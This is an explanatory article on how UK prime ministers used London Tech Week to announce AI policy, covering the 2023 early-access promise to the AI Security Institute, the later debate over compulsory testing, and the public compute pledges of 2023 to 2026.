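# London Tech Week as a stage for UK government AI announcements

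## What London Tech Week is and how governments announce policy there

London Tech Week is a commercial technology conference, usually held each June. Companies rent stands, founders look for investors, and a politician usually gives the opening speech on the first morning. British ministers have used that speech and the days around it to announce technology policy, much of it about artificial intelligence since 2023. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced there that three AI companies would give early access to their models for safety research. Keir Starmer used the opening speech in June 2025 and June 2026 to promise training for workers, AI tools for public services, and public money for computing power.

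A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sunak (2023) gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples in *PM London Tech Week speech*. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run such models. DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran AI policy from its creation in 2023 until summer 2026, when a new prime minister moved that responsibility into his own office.

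### From city festival to conference hall

The event began as a promotion for the capital. Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, launched the first "London Technology Week" in June 2014 with Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. It had more than 200 independently run events over five days, according to UKTN's *London Technology Week launches with promising signs for British tech* (2014). Its organisers included London & Partners, the city's official promotional company, which gets its money from the mayor and commercial partners.

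In August 2016 London & Partners brought in Informa, a publisher and exhibitions group, which added six of its own trade shows to the programme. Attendance at the previous edition had passed 40,000, and the partners wanted more than 100,000 within three years, according to Informa's *London Tech Week aims to become leading global festival of technology* (2016). They did not get there: Kai (2019), in *Founders Forum partners with Informa Tech*, gave 58,000 for 2019. (Kai also dated the event's birth to 2012, but the launch reports and the later anniversaries all fit 2014.)

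Founders Forum, an invitation-only network of technology entrepreneurs and investors, joined London Tech Week in November 2019. Flashes & Flames' *Informa boosts Tech Week* (2019) reported that Informa took a minority stake in the network to expand the event. The deal combined Informa's experience of running large exhibitions with Founders Forum's connections to the people exhibitors wanted to meet. London Tech Week (2023) still named Informa and London & Partners as the brand's owners, while Founders Forum describes itself as the event's producer in partnership with both. Carolyn Dawson, who ran Informa's technology division at the time of the deal, was chief executive of Founders Forum Group by 2023.

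The organisers expected 17,000 people in 2023 and advertised more than 30,000 for 2026. Neither number is directly comparable with the 58,000 of 2019, which counted visitors to over 300 events across the city. Much of the activity now happens at one venue. The 2022 conference used the Queen Elizabeth II Centre in Westminster, and in 2024 the event moved to Olympia, an exhibition hall in west London. TechInformed (2024) described the event there as starting to look like most other tech shows.

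### Who has spoken

Mayors of London opened the early editions of London Tech Week. Sadiq Khan opened it in 2017 (Mayor of London, *Mayor outlines ambition to make London world’s leading 'Smart City'*, 2017) and again in 2018, when the launch was held at the Francis Crick Institute (Francis Crick Institute, 2018). Theresa May, then prime minister, took part in 2018 by holding a roundtable for technology companies and an evening reception for more than 180 founders and investors at Downing Street. *£2.3 billion boost and 1,600 jobs created as UK tech goes global*, the press release for that day, followed the same order as later ones, with company investments first and then government commitments, including a £2.5 billion investment programme and a visa for start-up founders.

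A year later, on 10 June 2019, May opened the event itself and announced more than £150 million for quantum technology and new university places in AI (May, 2019, *PM speech opening London Tech Week*).

The pandemic then split the 2020 edition in two. Johnson, by now prime minister, recorded a video address for online sessions in June (UKTN, *Prime Minister Boris Johnson launches London Tech Week's virtual sessions*, 2020). For the main event in September, also online, Dowden, the Digital Secretary, spoke from a grocery warehouse and published a national data strategy (*Digital Secretary launches National Data Strategy*). His successor, Dorries, opened the September 2021 event after less than a week in the post. She called it "a baptism of fire" and promised mainly to listen (*Digital Secretary Nadine Dorries' London Tech Week keynote speech*, 2021).

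Sunak first opened the conference on 13 June 2022, as Chancellor of the Exchequer. In his speech, *Chancellor’s opening address to London Tech Week*, he launched a review of the country's future computing needs, three years before Starmer committed a billion pounds to compute. Sunak returned as prime minister on 12 June 2023. Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, spoke from the main stage the next morning, according to City AM's *What we learned from Keir Starmer on AI*. No prime minister came in 2024 because a general election campaign was under way. Starmer gave the opening speech as prime minister on 9 June 2025 and again on 8 June 2026.

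Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, two weeks after the second of those speeches, following severe local election defeats (Outlook India, 2026). He stayed on as caretaker until Labour had chosen a successor. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, took office on 20 July, the date of *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (Burnham, 2026). In their list of the week's biggest announcements, published after Starmer had left office, the organisers credited the main ones to a "Former Prime Minister" (London Tech Week, 2026).

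### How an announcement is put together

On Sunday 8 June 2025, the evening before London Tech Week, Starmer held a private reception at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence. The guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also attended, according to Sifted's *Keir Starmer courts tech leaders at exclusive party* (2025). The next morning, Huang sat beside Starmer on stage and thanked him for "a terrific event".

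The government issues its press release before the speech, which lets reporters write the story overnight. *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), issued that June, is almost entirely in the future tense, with phrases such as the prime minister "will argue", "will say" and "is expected to tell". Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) is timestamped 4:59am on the day of the speech. The 2025 equivalent, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, is dated 8 June but refers to Monday 9 June as "today" and says the Chequers reception took place "yesterday". Opposition parties also release the content of speeches in advance. LBC's *Put ‘public good’ at heart of AI and new tech* (2023) reported at 10:34pm on 12 June 2023 what Starmer was "set to warn" the following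 day.

Most of the 2023 release, by length, is praise. It quotes thirteen business figures, including the heads of Darktrace, Monzo and Zoopla, as well as Hassabis, who looked forward to discussing AI with the prime minister at the event. Two of the thirteen, Dawson and a managing director at London & Partners, worked for the conference's organisers. In 2025 the government published six outside endorsements. Four came from companies that had just joined the training partnership announced in the same release (Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intuit), one from Huang, whose company had signed two agreements with the government that day, and one from Dawson. All six had a stake in the announcement or the event, so the quotations are evidence of little beyond who was taking part.

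The advance press release leaves out some announcements. In 2023 the government included the £100 million AI taskforce and the coming safety summit but held back the labs' promise of access, which Sunak revealed on stage. The 2025 release covers skills and does not mention the £1 billion for compute. A reporter who filed from either release at five in the morning would have missed the announcement with the longest-lasting consequences.

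The prime minister then gives a speech that combines company news with government policy. Sunak announced the launch of HSBC Innovation Banking, the business that grew out of the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm. In *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, Starmer (2025) announced that Liquidity, a finance company, was putting its European headquarters in London. He called this a £1.5 billion investment and "a vote of confidence" in the government's AI plan. The transcripts on the government's website are a good record of such speeches, but they are not always complete. Officials removed political content from *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) in four places.

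A company chief usually follows. In 2025 it was Huang, for an "in conversation" session with Starmer, and in 2026 it was a speaker from the chipmaker AMD. Other firms time their own news for the same morning, as the data-centre companies Nscale and Nebius did in 2025. The government or the organisers then add up the investments, which came to £2.3 billion in 2018, £1.2 billion in 2019 and more than £6 billion in 2026. These totals include plans that run for years (AMD's share of the 2026 figure was "up to £2 billion over five years"). They don't show that any company invested because of the conference or the policy, and the organisers themselves used the word "coincided" to describe the 2026 investments.

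The government and its partners use the rest of the week to repeat announcements and work out details. In 2025 Microsoft's UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, endorsed the training pledge in the press release and again in his keynote the same day (Microsoft, 2025). Starmer hosted entrepreneurs in Downing Street on the Tuesday. The government announced the training partnership before its member companies had agreed how it would work, and they were due to meet the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, later that week to agree terms of reference. Other ministers take the later speaking slots. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, appeared on the same day as Sunak in 2023. In 2026 the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, presented AI tools for courts and probation on the second day, when the Technology Secretary also spoke (Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

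### Empty slots and old news

By convention, ministers hold back major new policy during an election campaign, and the 2024 conference fell in the middle of one. TechInformed reported "little promise of any major policy announcements" on the opening day. Khan gave the first speech and joked that the organisers had wanted to show off the latest AI-generated robot but Sunak was unavailable. Companies filled the time instead. The founder of Wayve, a self-driving car company, talked about its recent $1 billion funding round, and NatWest presented a new version of its customer-service chatbot. The conference still worked well as a trade show, which suggests that the government relies on it more than the reverse.

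Another problem is that a busier programme has more speeches than news. Kyle spoke on 10 June 2025, the day after Starmer. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle recycles old announcements at London Tech Week* complained that he had repeated existing plans and added only OpenBind, a project to build a large database of how drugs bind to proteins.

The text of the speech supports most of the charge. In *Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week 2025*, Kyle (2025) repeated the £1 billion for compute, the skills drive and a tool for digitising planning records, all of which Starmer had covered the day before. Besides OpenBind, he also announced a World Economic Forum centre for AI at Imperial College London, which City AM left out, and £25 million for a fellowship scheme, which the newspaper considered already trailed. The new material was small next to what he repeated. DSIT did not really dispute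 the point. "Not every word a minister speaks needs to be news to the world," a spokesperson told City AM, adding that it was right for Kyle to tell a technology audience about his department's work.

### Why announce to the industry, and where else governments do it

The government's other argument for attending is that ministers learn from the people they meet. Starmer told the 2025 audience that "the conversations we have in the margins" mattered because government could create the right conditions for business only by having them, and that those present could put their "fingerprints" on policy. A year later he said such conversations had shown him what held companies back. This argument is reasonable for visas, listing rules or planning law, because founders know where the delays are, but these conversations are also a form of lobbying. The official summary of May's 2018 Downing Street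 roundtable, *PM's roundtable with the tech industry* (2018), recorded that the guests welcomed a £2.5 billion fund for companies like theirs. The argument is weaker for safety policy, because the firms attending are the ones the government proposes to test.

The UK government also has a competitive motive. VivaTech, the French equivalent, opened in Paris two days after Starmer's 2025 speech, and Sifted expected France to try to outdo Britain.

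Some of the largest AI announcements of these years were made outside London Tech Week. Sunak revealed the global AI safety summit on a trip to the United States the week before his 2023 speech at the conference. Starmer's main statement of AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was a written document published in January 2025. The government accepted all 50 of its recommendations, which are much easier to check later than a speech because they are numbered. The plan did not say how much its promised expansion of public compute would cost, and the government gave that figure at the conference in June. The Treasury also announces budgets at its own events, and the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' funding for several years, came two days after Starmer spoke at the conference.

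Burnham has not yet had a London Tech Week to open, but his first months suggest he announces policy differently. On 24 July 2026 he used a Cabinet Office press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), to set up an AI Taskforce and move the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, into the prime minister's office. In September he offered British leadership on global AI standards, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026). He still speaks at conferences, including one in Manchester on 9 October (Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit*). Three days later his AI minister spoke on security at Imperial College (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

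Burnham gave his most serious warning about AI in Parliament, on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that countries must agree to keep humans in control of AI systems, and he announced a new Cabinet committee on the subject. The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has no endorsements from executives, but it says Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend to ask how worried they were.

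## The 2023 promise of early access to AI models, and the promises of law that followed

On 12 June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. British law did not require them to do so at the time and still does not.

### The speech of June 2023

Sunak asked the audience to judge the government "not by our words, but our actions", and set out a three-part plan for safe AI. Britain would do safety research at home, with £100 million for an expert taskforce. It would organise international cooperation by hosting the first global summit on AI safety later that year, and Sunak wanted the country to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. It would also use AI to improve public services, and he counted £900 million for compute in this part of the plan.

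The government had already announced the £100 million in March for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). The day after the speech, the New Statesman pointed out that the taskforce's original press release, in April, had put more weight on building AI models than on safety. By June, however, Sunak was presenting the same sum as the largest any government had dedicated to AI safety. He said he was emphasising safety because the pioneers of AI were themselves warning about its dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all".

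The taskforce continued after the government that created it left office. Sunak made it permanent in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which had testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore from the start, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Seven other countries had set up similar bodies by late 2025, but Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described the British one as the only one with good resources. Speaking to MPs in November 2026, Burnham, from the opposing party, credited Sunak with founding the institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

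### What the labs agreed to

Sunak gave the access promise one sentence of the speech, saying the three labs had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The wording doesn't specify whether this covers every new model or only some. "Early" suggests that testers see a model before the public does, but "priority" could mean only that they get access ahead of other customers to a product already on sale, and the "or" means a lab could choose either. Sunak named no consequence for a lab that declined.

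He also didn't say how deep the access would go. A tester with black-box access types in questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. A tester with white-box access can inspect the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access is between the two. RUSI, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommended that developers, testers and governments all adopt these terms so that they know what they are agreeing to. Companies surround their models with filters that block dangerous requests and that ordinary customers can't switch off. A tester who can't remove the filters learns little about the model underneath. By July 2026 AISI was running cyber tests with the companies' filters switched off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*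 (2026).

It is unclear whether the labs ever put the June promise in writing. A week after the speech, The Next Web still could not tell what the companies had pledged to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, firms this closely involved could shape safety policy to suit themselves.

Sunak made a second and more definite promise on 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park. He said governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", as quoted in the AI Safety Newsletter. This promise specified new models and a deadline, and it involved several governments. But Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that Sunak did not explain how it differed from the June commitment, or whether governments would receive the weights or only use the models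 through an ordinary software connection. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) could not establish whether the promise was binding. The AI Security Institute's later summary, *First AI Safety Summit*, describes a milder agreement between leaders and companies on "the importance of testing".

The difference between the June and November promises matters for judging the labs, because a company that gave AISI generous access to a model already on sale would have kept the first but broken the second.

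### Whether the labs kept their word

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to its models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," said Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

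Some people in the field disputed this, saying they had heard privately that DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early. Such hearsay is hard to weigh against a named founder's explanation of why the tests were difficult. AISI's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report*, also came from models that were already public. That fits Politico's story but doesn't prove it, since AISI might have tested unreleased models without saying so.

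Better evidence came at the end of 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In autumn 2025 the two companies described further voluntary work with both institutes, and AISI wrote that developers were giving it deep access to their systems (Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). But Google, the lab with the best record in 2024, reportedly shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI in 2025 only after releasing it to the public. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model, but it did not address the complaint about timing.

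The government's figures have the same weakness. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before deployment and some after, but he did not say how many fell in each group (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In January 2026 a questioner noted that Google had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

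Ministers were more willing to discuss access, despite the sensitivities, when the news was good. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside America to receive it for safety testing, and published findings within six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had seen both Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

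Narayan made the strongest claim at a hearing on 8 July 2026, transcribed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AISI had evaluated all their recent core models. He did not know about "the first generation of models", so his evidence does not settle the argument over 2024. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents the companies publish with them, and offered the committee more detail.

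On this evidence, the three labs were keeping the 2023 promise much better in 2026 than in 2024, and the tests had some effect. Narayan told Parliament in March that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But early access can still come too late for AISI to finish testing. The labs also don't fully control the access they promised. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

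### What "safety" meant on stage

In 2023, Sunak focused on the danger of the models themselves. Two years later, Starmer opened the conference without mentioning model safety or AISI, which had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name four months earlier. He treated people's worries about their jobs as an obstacle to adoption, and said they were a far greater challenge than regulation.

Safety was again a theme in June 2026, but with a different meaning. Starmer said the government's approach "must start with safety" and gave two examples. One was people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create explicit images. "So we took them on," he said. The other was children sending and receiving nude pictures on their phones. He called on technology companies to build controls into devices to prevent this, and said that if they chose not to, "we will change the law".

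The published speech sets no deadline, but the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Government threatens to change the law* (2026), reported a deadline of three months. It also reported a wider demand, which covered taking and viewing such images as well as sharing them. The three months ended in September, when Burnham was prime minister. Starmer moved faster on a related promise. A week after the conference, he announced a ban on under-16s using a range of social media apps, which he expected to take effect early in 2027 (Hui and Melley, *UK bans children younger than 16 from using social media apps*, 2026).

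These harms had already happened, unlike the extreme risks Sunak had in mind, and they are easier to explain to a parent. Still, it is odd that Starmer passed over AISI two months after its work on Mythos, which had brought the institute its best publicity ever.

In March 2026 a questioner in Parliament asked what the government knew about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok. Narayan again declined to give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Sunak had named only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in his June 2023 speech, and Narayan's July 2026 claim of full coverage also referred to those three labs, not xAI.

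### Labour's promises of law

Starmer's willingness to threaten phone makers with legislation contrasts with what happened to an older Labour promise to regulate AI. In June 2023, the day after Sunak's speech, Starmer told the same conference that AI needed an "overarching regulatory framework". Sunak's government did not want one, and its white paper that spring had left AI to existing regulators, without a new law or a dedicated authority. At Bletchley his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said no AI legislation was planned for the next session of Parliament, and Sunak argued that the state had to be able to test models before it could regulate them (BNN Bloomberg (2023)).

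Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, made the promise more specific at the 2024 conference, during the election campaign, when he said a Labour government would legislate to make the labs release their safety data. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies concerned (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Once in office, ministers told a Commons committee that they agreed AI needed its own legislation. They said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, and would put AISI on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

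The promised law did not follow. When asked in October 2025 about making tests before release compulsory, Narayan pointed to the voluntary ones. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, wrote that December that the government had chosen lighter regulation than it once planned, although the public wanted stricter controls. On 18 November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. A lab that refused to share its next model with AISI would be breaking its promise, but it would not be breaking the law.

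### Access by consent or by law

Narayan did not rule out a law, but in his July evidence to the Business and Trade Committee he defended this arrangement on the grounds that it works. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained unreleased models by statute, while Britain had obtained them by building a team that the labs found useful. He called the resulting access "very tenuous", so anyone who wants to replace the arrangement has to show that Britain would not lose that access.

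This is a decent argument about seeing models but a much weaker one about stopping them. When Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not prevent a release, Narayan agreed, saying, "We cannot stop those models." He argued that Britain can't stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download, so the country should prepare its defences rather than hope to contain the technology. But a power to stop releases may still be worth having even if it fails against some developers, and Britain deals every week with the three labs in the 2023 promise.

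Five days after that hearing, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it found harm. The institute thought highly of AISI's technical work but, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), complained that nobody has to act on what AISI finds. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) praised AISI as highly effective but considered its operating model under threat because it depends on the labs' goodwill.

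Two parliamentary committees have pressed the same case. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said it was a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). That committee was concerned about discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems, so a law that only forced labs to hand over models would not satisfy it.

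The November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is closest to the 2023 Tech Week promise of early access. The MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They had already been unhappy about accountability, because they had asked to meet AISI in July and received no confirmation until September (Business and Trade Committee (2026)).

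Supporters of a law disagree about whether AISI should be the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants it to take on that role. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) favoured a narrow law on frontier models but opposed making AISI a regulator. Giving AISI that power would involve a trade-off, since engineers may speak less freely to people who can block their product. eWeek noted that a law would also have to specify whether testers examine only the model or the agent built on it as well, with its tools, passwords and internet connection.

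Burnham has asked for some of what the MPs want, but from other countries first. On 30 November he proposed four principles to the Liaison Committee: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the experts might work inside the labs, according to the transcript in Byrne. AISI had warned him in a letter that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. That warning brought the prime minister's idea of safety back to roughly where Sunak's had been. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" along the lines of the four principles. The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions only one bill, on cyber security. The bill brings data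 centres under tougher rules and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, but the account mentions no duty to hand models to AISI.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that international agreement will come before any dedicated domestic law. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). The risk is plausible, because the labs are foreign and Britain is one market among many. But six months earlier the government had been ready to threaten phone makers with a law, and most of them are foreign too.

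## Pledges of computing power from 2023 to 2026

Prime ministers have promised public money for compute at three London Tech Weeks. Sunak cited £900 million in 2023, and Starmer announced £1 billion in 2025 and about £400 million in 2026. Adding these sums would overstate the total, because Labour cancelled the biggest project in the £900 million, and the £400 million probably comes out of the £1 billion.

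### What became of Sunak's £900 million

Hunt had announced the £900 million in the March 2023 Budget, three months before Sunak mentioned it. It was to pay for an exascale supercomputer, which does at least a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a set of AI supercomputers that researchers, companies and public bodies can use free of charge.

The first stage of the Research Resource went ahead at a cost of £250 million and consists of Dawn, at Cambridge, and Isambard-AI, at Bristol, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The Conservatives chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine in October 2023, but Labour cancelled it in August 2024, a month after taking office. Labour cut £1.3 billion in total, about £800 million from the Edinburgh machine and £500 million from the expansion of the Research Resource.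 It said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it, which they disputed. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, later complained that "inconsistent compute policy" had made a shortage of machines worse.

### Starmer and Huang on stage

Ten months after that cut, on 9 June 2025, Starmer told the conference that the government was committing "an extra £1 billion" to "scale up our compute power by a factor of 20". He said this would make Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and provide the infrastructure for AI in public services. He didn't say when the increase would arrive or what would be multiplied by 20. The target covers only the AI Research Resource, although "our compute power" sounds like the whole country's.

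Huang then joined him for their conversation. He called Britain's AI community one of the richest on the planet and named DeepMind, Wayve and Synthesia, according to Sifted's *Nvidia’s chief says UK is missing AI infrastructure* (2025). But he said that the UK was the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. "You can't do machine learning without machines," he said, and argued that supercomputers on British soil would attract more start-ups.

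This was a criticism of Britain but also an endorsement of what Starmer had just announced. It was somewhat unfair, because Isambard-AI in Bristol, which runs on Nvidia's chips, was a month from its official launch.

That morning, Nvidia announced a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum in *AI Maker, Not an AI Taker*, which borrowed its title from Starmer's slogan. The forum's founding members were Babcock, BAE Systems, Barclays, BT, National Grid and Standard Chartered. Nvidia was also opening a technology centre to train developers, supporting a testing environment for financial firms at the Financial Conduct Authority, and working with DSIT on AI for future mobile networks. Two cloud companies were installing its latest Blackwell chips in Britain. Nscale promised 10,000 by the end of 2026, and Nebius 4,000.

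Nvidia makes money from nearly everything on that list. Its biggest customers are a handful of American cloud companies, and a government that wants its own computing capacity is an additional buyer. Researchers who learn to program on Nvidia's chips at public expense are also likely to want them later. Later that week, Huang gave a keynote at Nvidia's event at VivaTech.

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) supports the claim of a shortage. It describes public systems as routinely oversubscribed, with most due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The economic case that Nvidia quoted is less certain. The consultancy Public First had found that regions with more data centres grow faster, and estimated that doubling access could be worth £36.5 billion a year. But companies also put data centres where the economy is already strong, so the causation may partly run the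 other way.

### Can £1 billion buy twenty times as much?

The roadmap, published five weeks after the speech, supplied the missing details. The AI Research Resource had 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 and would have 420 by 2030. "Exascale" also refers to exaFLOPS, but an AI exaFLOP is much easier to reach than the exascale that Edinburgh lost, because AI models can work with shorter, less precise numbers than a climate simulation needs, and chips process the shorter numbers much faster.

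At 2025 prices, £1 billion would not pay for the planned increase from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. The first stage of the Research Resource cost £250 million for about 22 AI exaFLOPS (21 at Bristol and 1 at Cambridge), or roughly £11 million each. Spending £1 billion on the additional 399 would allow £2.5 million each, so the government needs computing power to become between four and five times cheaper.

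A count of chips shows the same problem. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, and reaching the target with identical hardware would take about 109,000. £1 billion would provide less than £10,000 for each additional chip, even if none of it were spent on buildings or electricity.

The government is counting on being able to buy better hardware later. Each generation of AI chips does more calculations for the money, and the roadmap schedules much of the spending for later years, with over £300 million expected in 2029 alone. The government also plans to rent cloud capacity and bring in private partners, who could pay some of the construction costs. A fall of that size over four or five years is plausible in this industry.

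The roadmap explains an AI exaFLOP only in terms of calculations per second and doesn't fix the length of the numbers used. Newer chips can work with even shorter numbers, which raises their score without making them proportionately better at older tasks. The government could therefore reach 420 AI exaFLOPs partly by counting calculations on shorter numbers.

Waiting carries a political risk, though, because Britain must hold a general election by August 2029 and much of the money depends on the next government. After taking office in 2024, Labour shelved supercomputer projects that the Conservatives had pledged.

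### How much of the £1 billion was new

Sources disagree about when the government first announced the £1 billion. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) dates it to the action plan of January 2025, and Sifted also treated it as a January measure. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* and techUK attribute it to the Spending Review.

Starmer's pledge on 9 June repeated the January plan's target of a twentyfold increase in computing power and its line about makers and takers, and added the cost. The money came from the Spending Review, so he was announcing part of the Treasury's settlement two days early. His pledge had firmer backing than Sunak's because the departmental budget to fund it was set the same week.

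The money is harder to describe as "extra" if the comparison starts before August 2024, when Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of planned funding. The Spending Review also committed up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, slightly less than the £800 million Labour had withdrawn. The two commitments total up to £1.75 billion, so by this measure researchers gained up to £450 million but were set back by about a year.

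The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report for the plan's first anniversary, overstated the price of the target. It claimed a commitment of £2 billion to expand compute twentyfold, but in the roadmap £2 billion is the budget for all public research computing, including Edinburgh. The Edinburgh machine is separate from the AI Research Resource and does not count towards the target of 420.

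### The chips and the supercomputer of June 2026

Starmer's main compute announcement at the 2026 conference was a commitment to buy around £400 million of specialist AI chips. On the same day Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer.

The £400 million is part of the £750 million, which is part of the £1.1 billion, though a listener could easily have added all three and arrived at £2.25 billion. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) divides the rest into £120 million to help companies design and test new chips, £18 million for hardware security research, £80 million for skills, and up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for an investment fund that Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm, will run.

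Those items add up to about £1.12 billion, but only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The plan describes the total as "public and private investment".

The most unusual item was a £150 million advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that isn't on the market yet, provided it meets a specification agreed beforehand. A chip start-up has to spend millions on design and prototypes before it can sell anything, and investors hesitate because large customers rarely take a risk on an unproven supplier. If the government promises to be the first customer, the company can show investors a likely source of income. Once its chips are running in a public supercomputer, it can also show other buyers how they perform on real work.

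The government pays only for hardware that meets the specification, so taxpayers lose less than they would with a grant if the technology fails. The government can still end up with working chips that few researchers know how to program.

The £150 million is for inference chips, which run trained AI models. Inference suits newcomers better than training, where Nvidia is strongest, because a chip that does one job can be simpler and use less power. The government had already announced £100 million for this commitment, so £50 million was new. A further £250 million will buy other specialised chips later.

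The supercomputer in the hardware plan was a new project, though not every part of it was obviously new. It is easily confused with the Edinburgh supercomputer from the 2025 Spending Review, because both are £750 million projects. The Edinburgh machine is mainly for scientific modelling and simulation. The one in the hardware plan is for AI, will mix several kinds of processor and is due in 2030.

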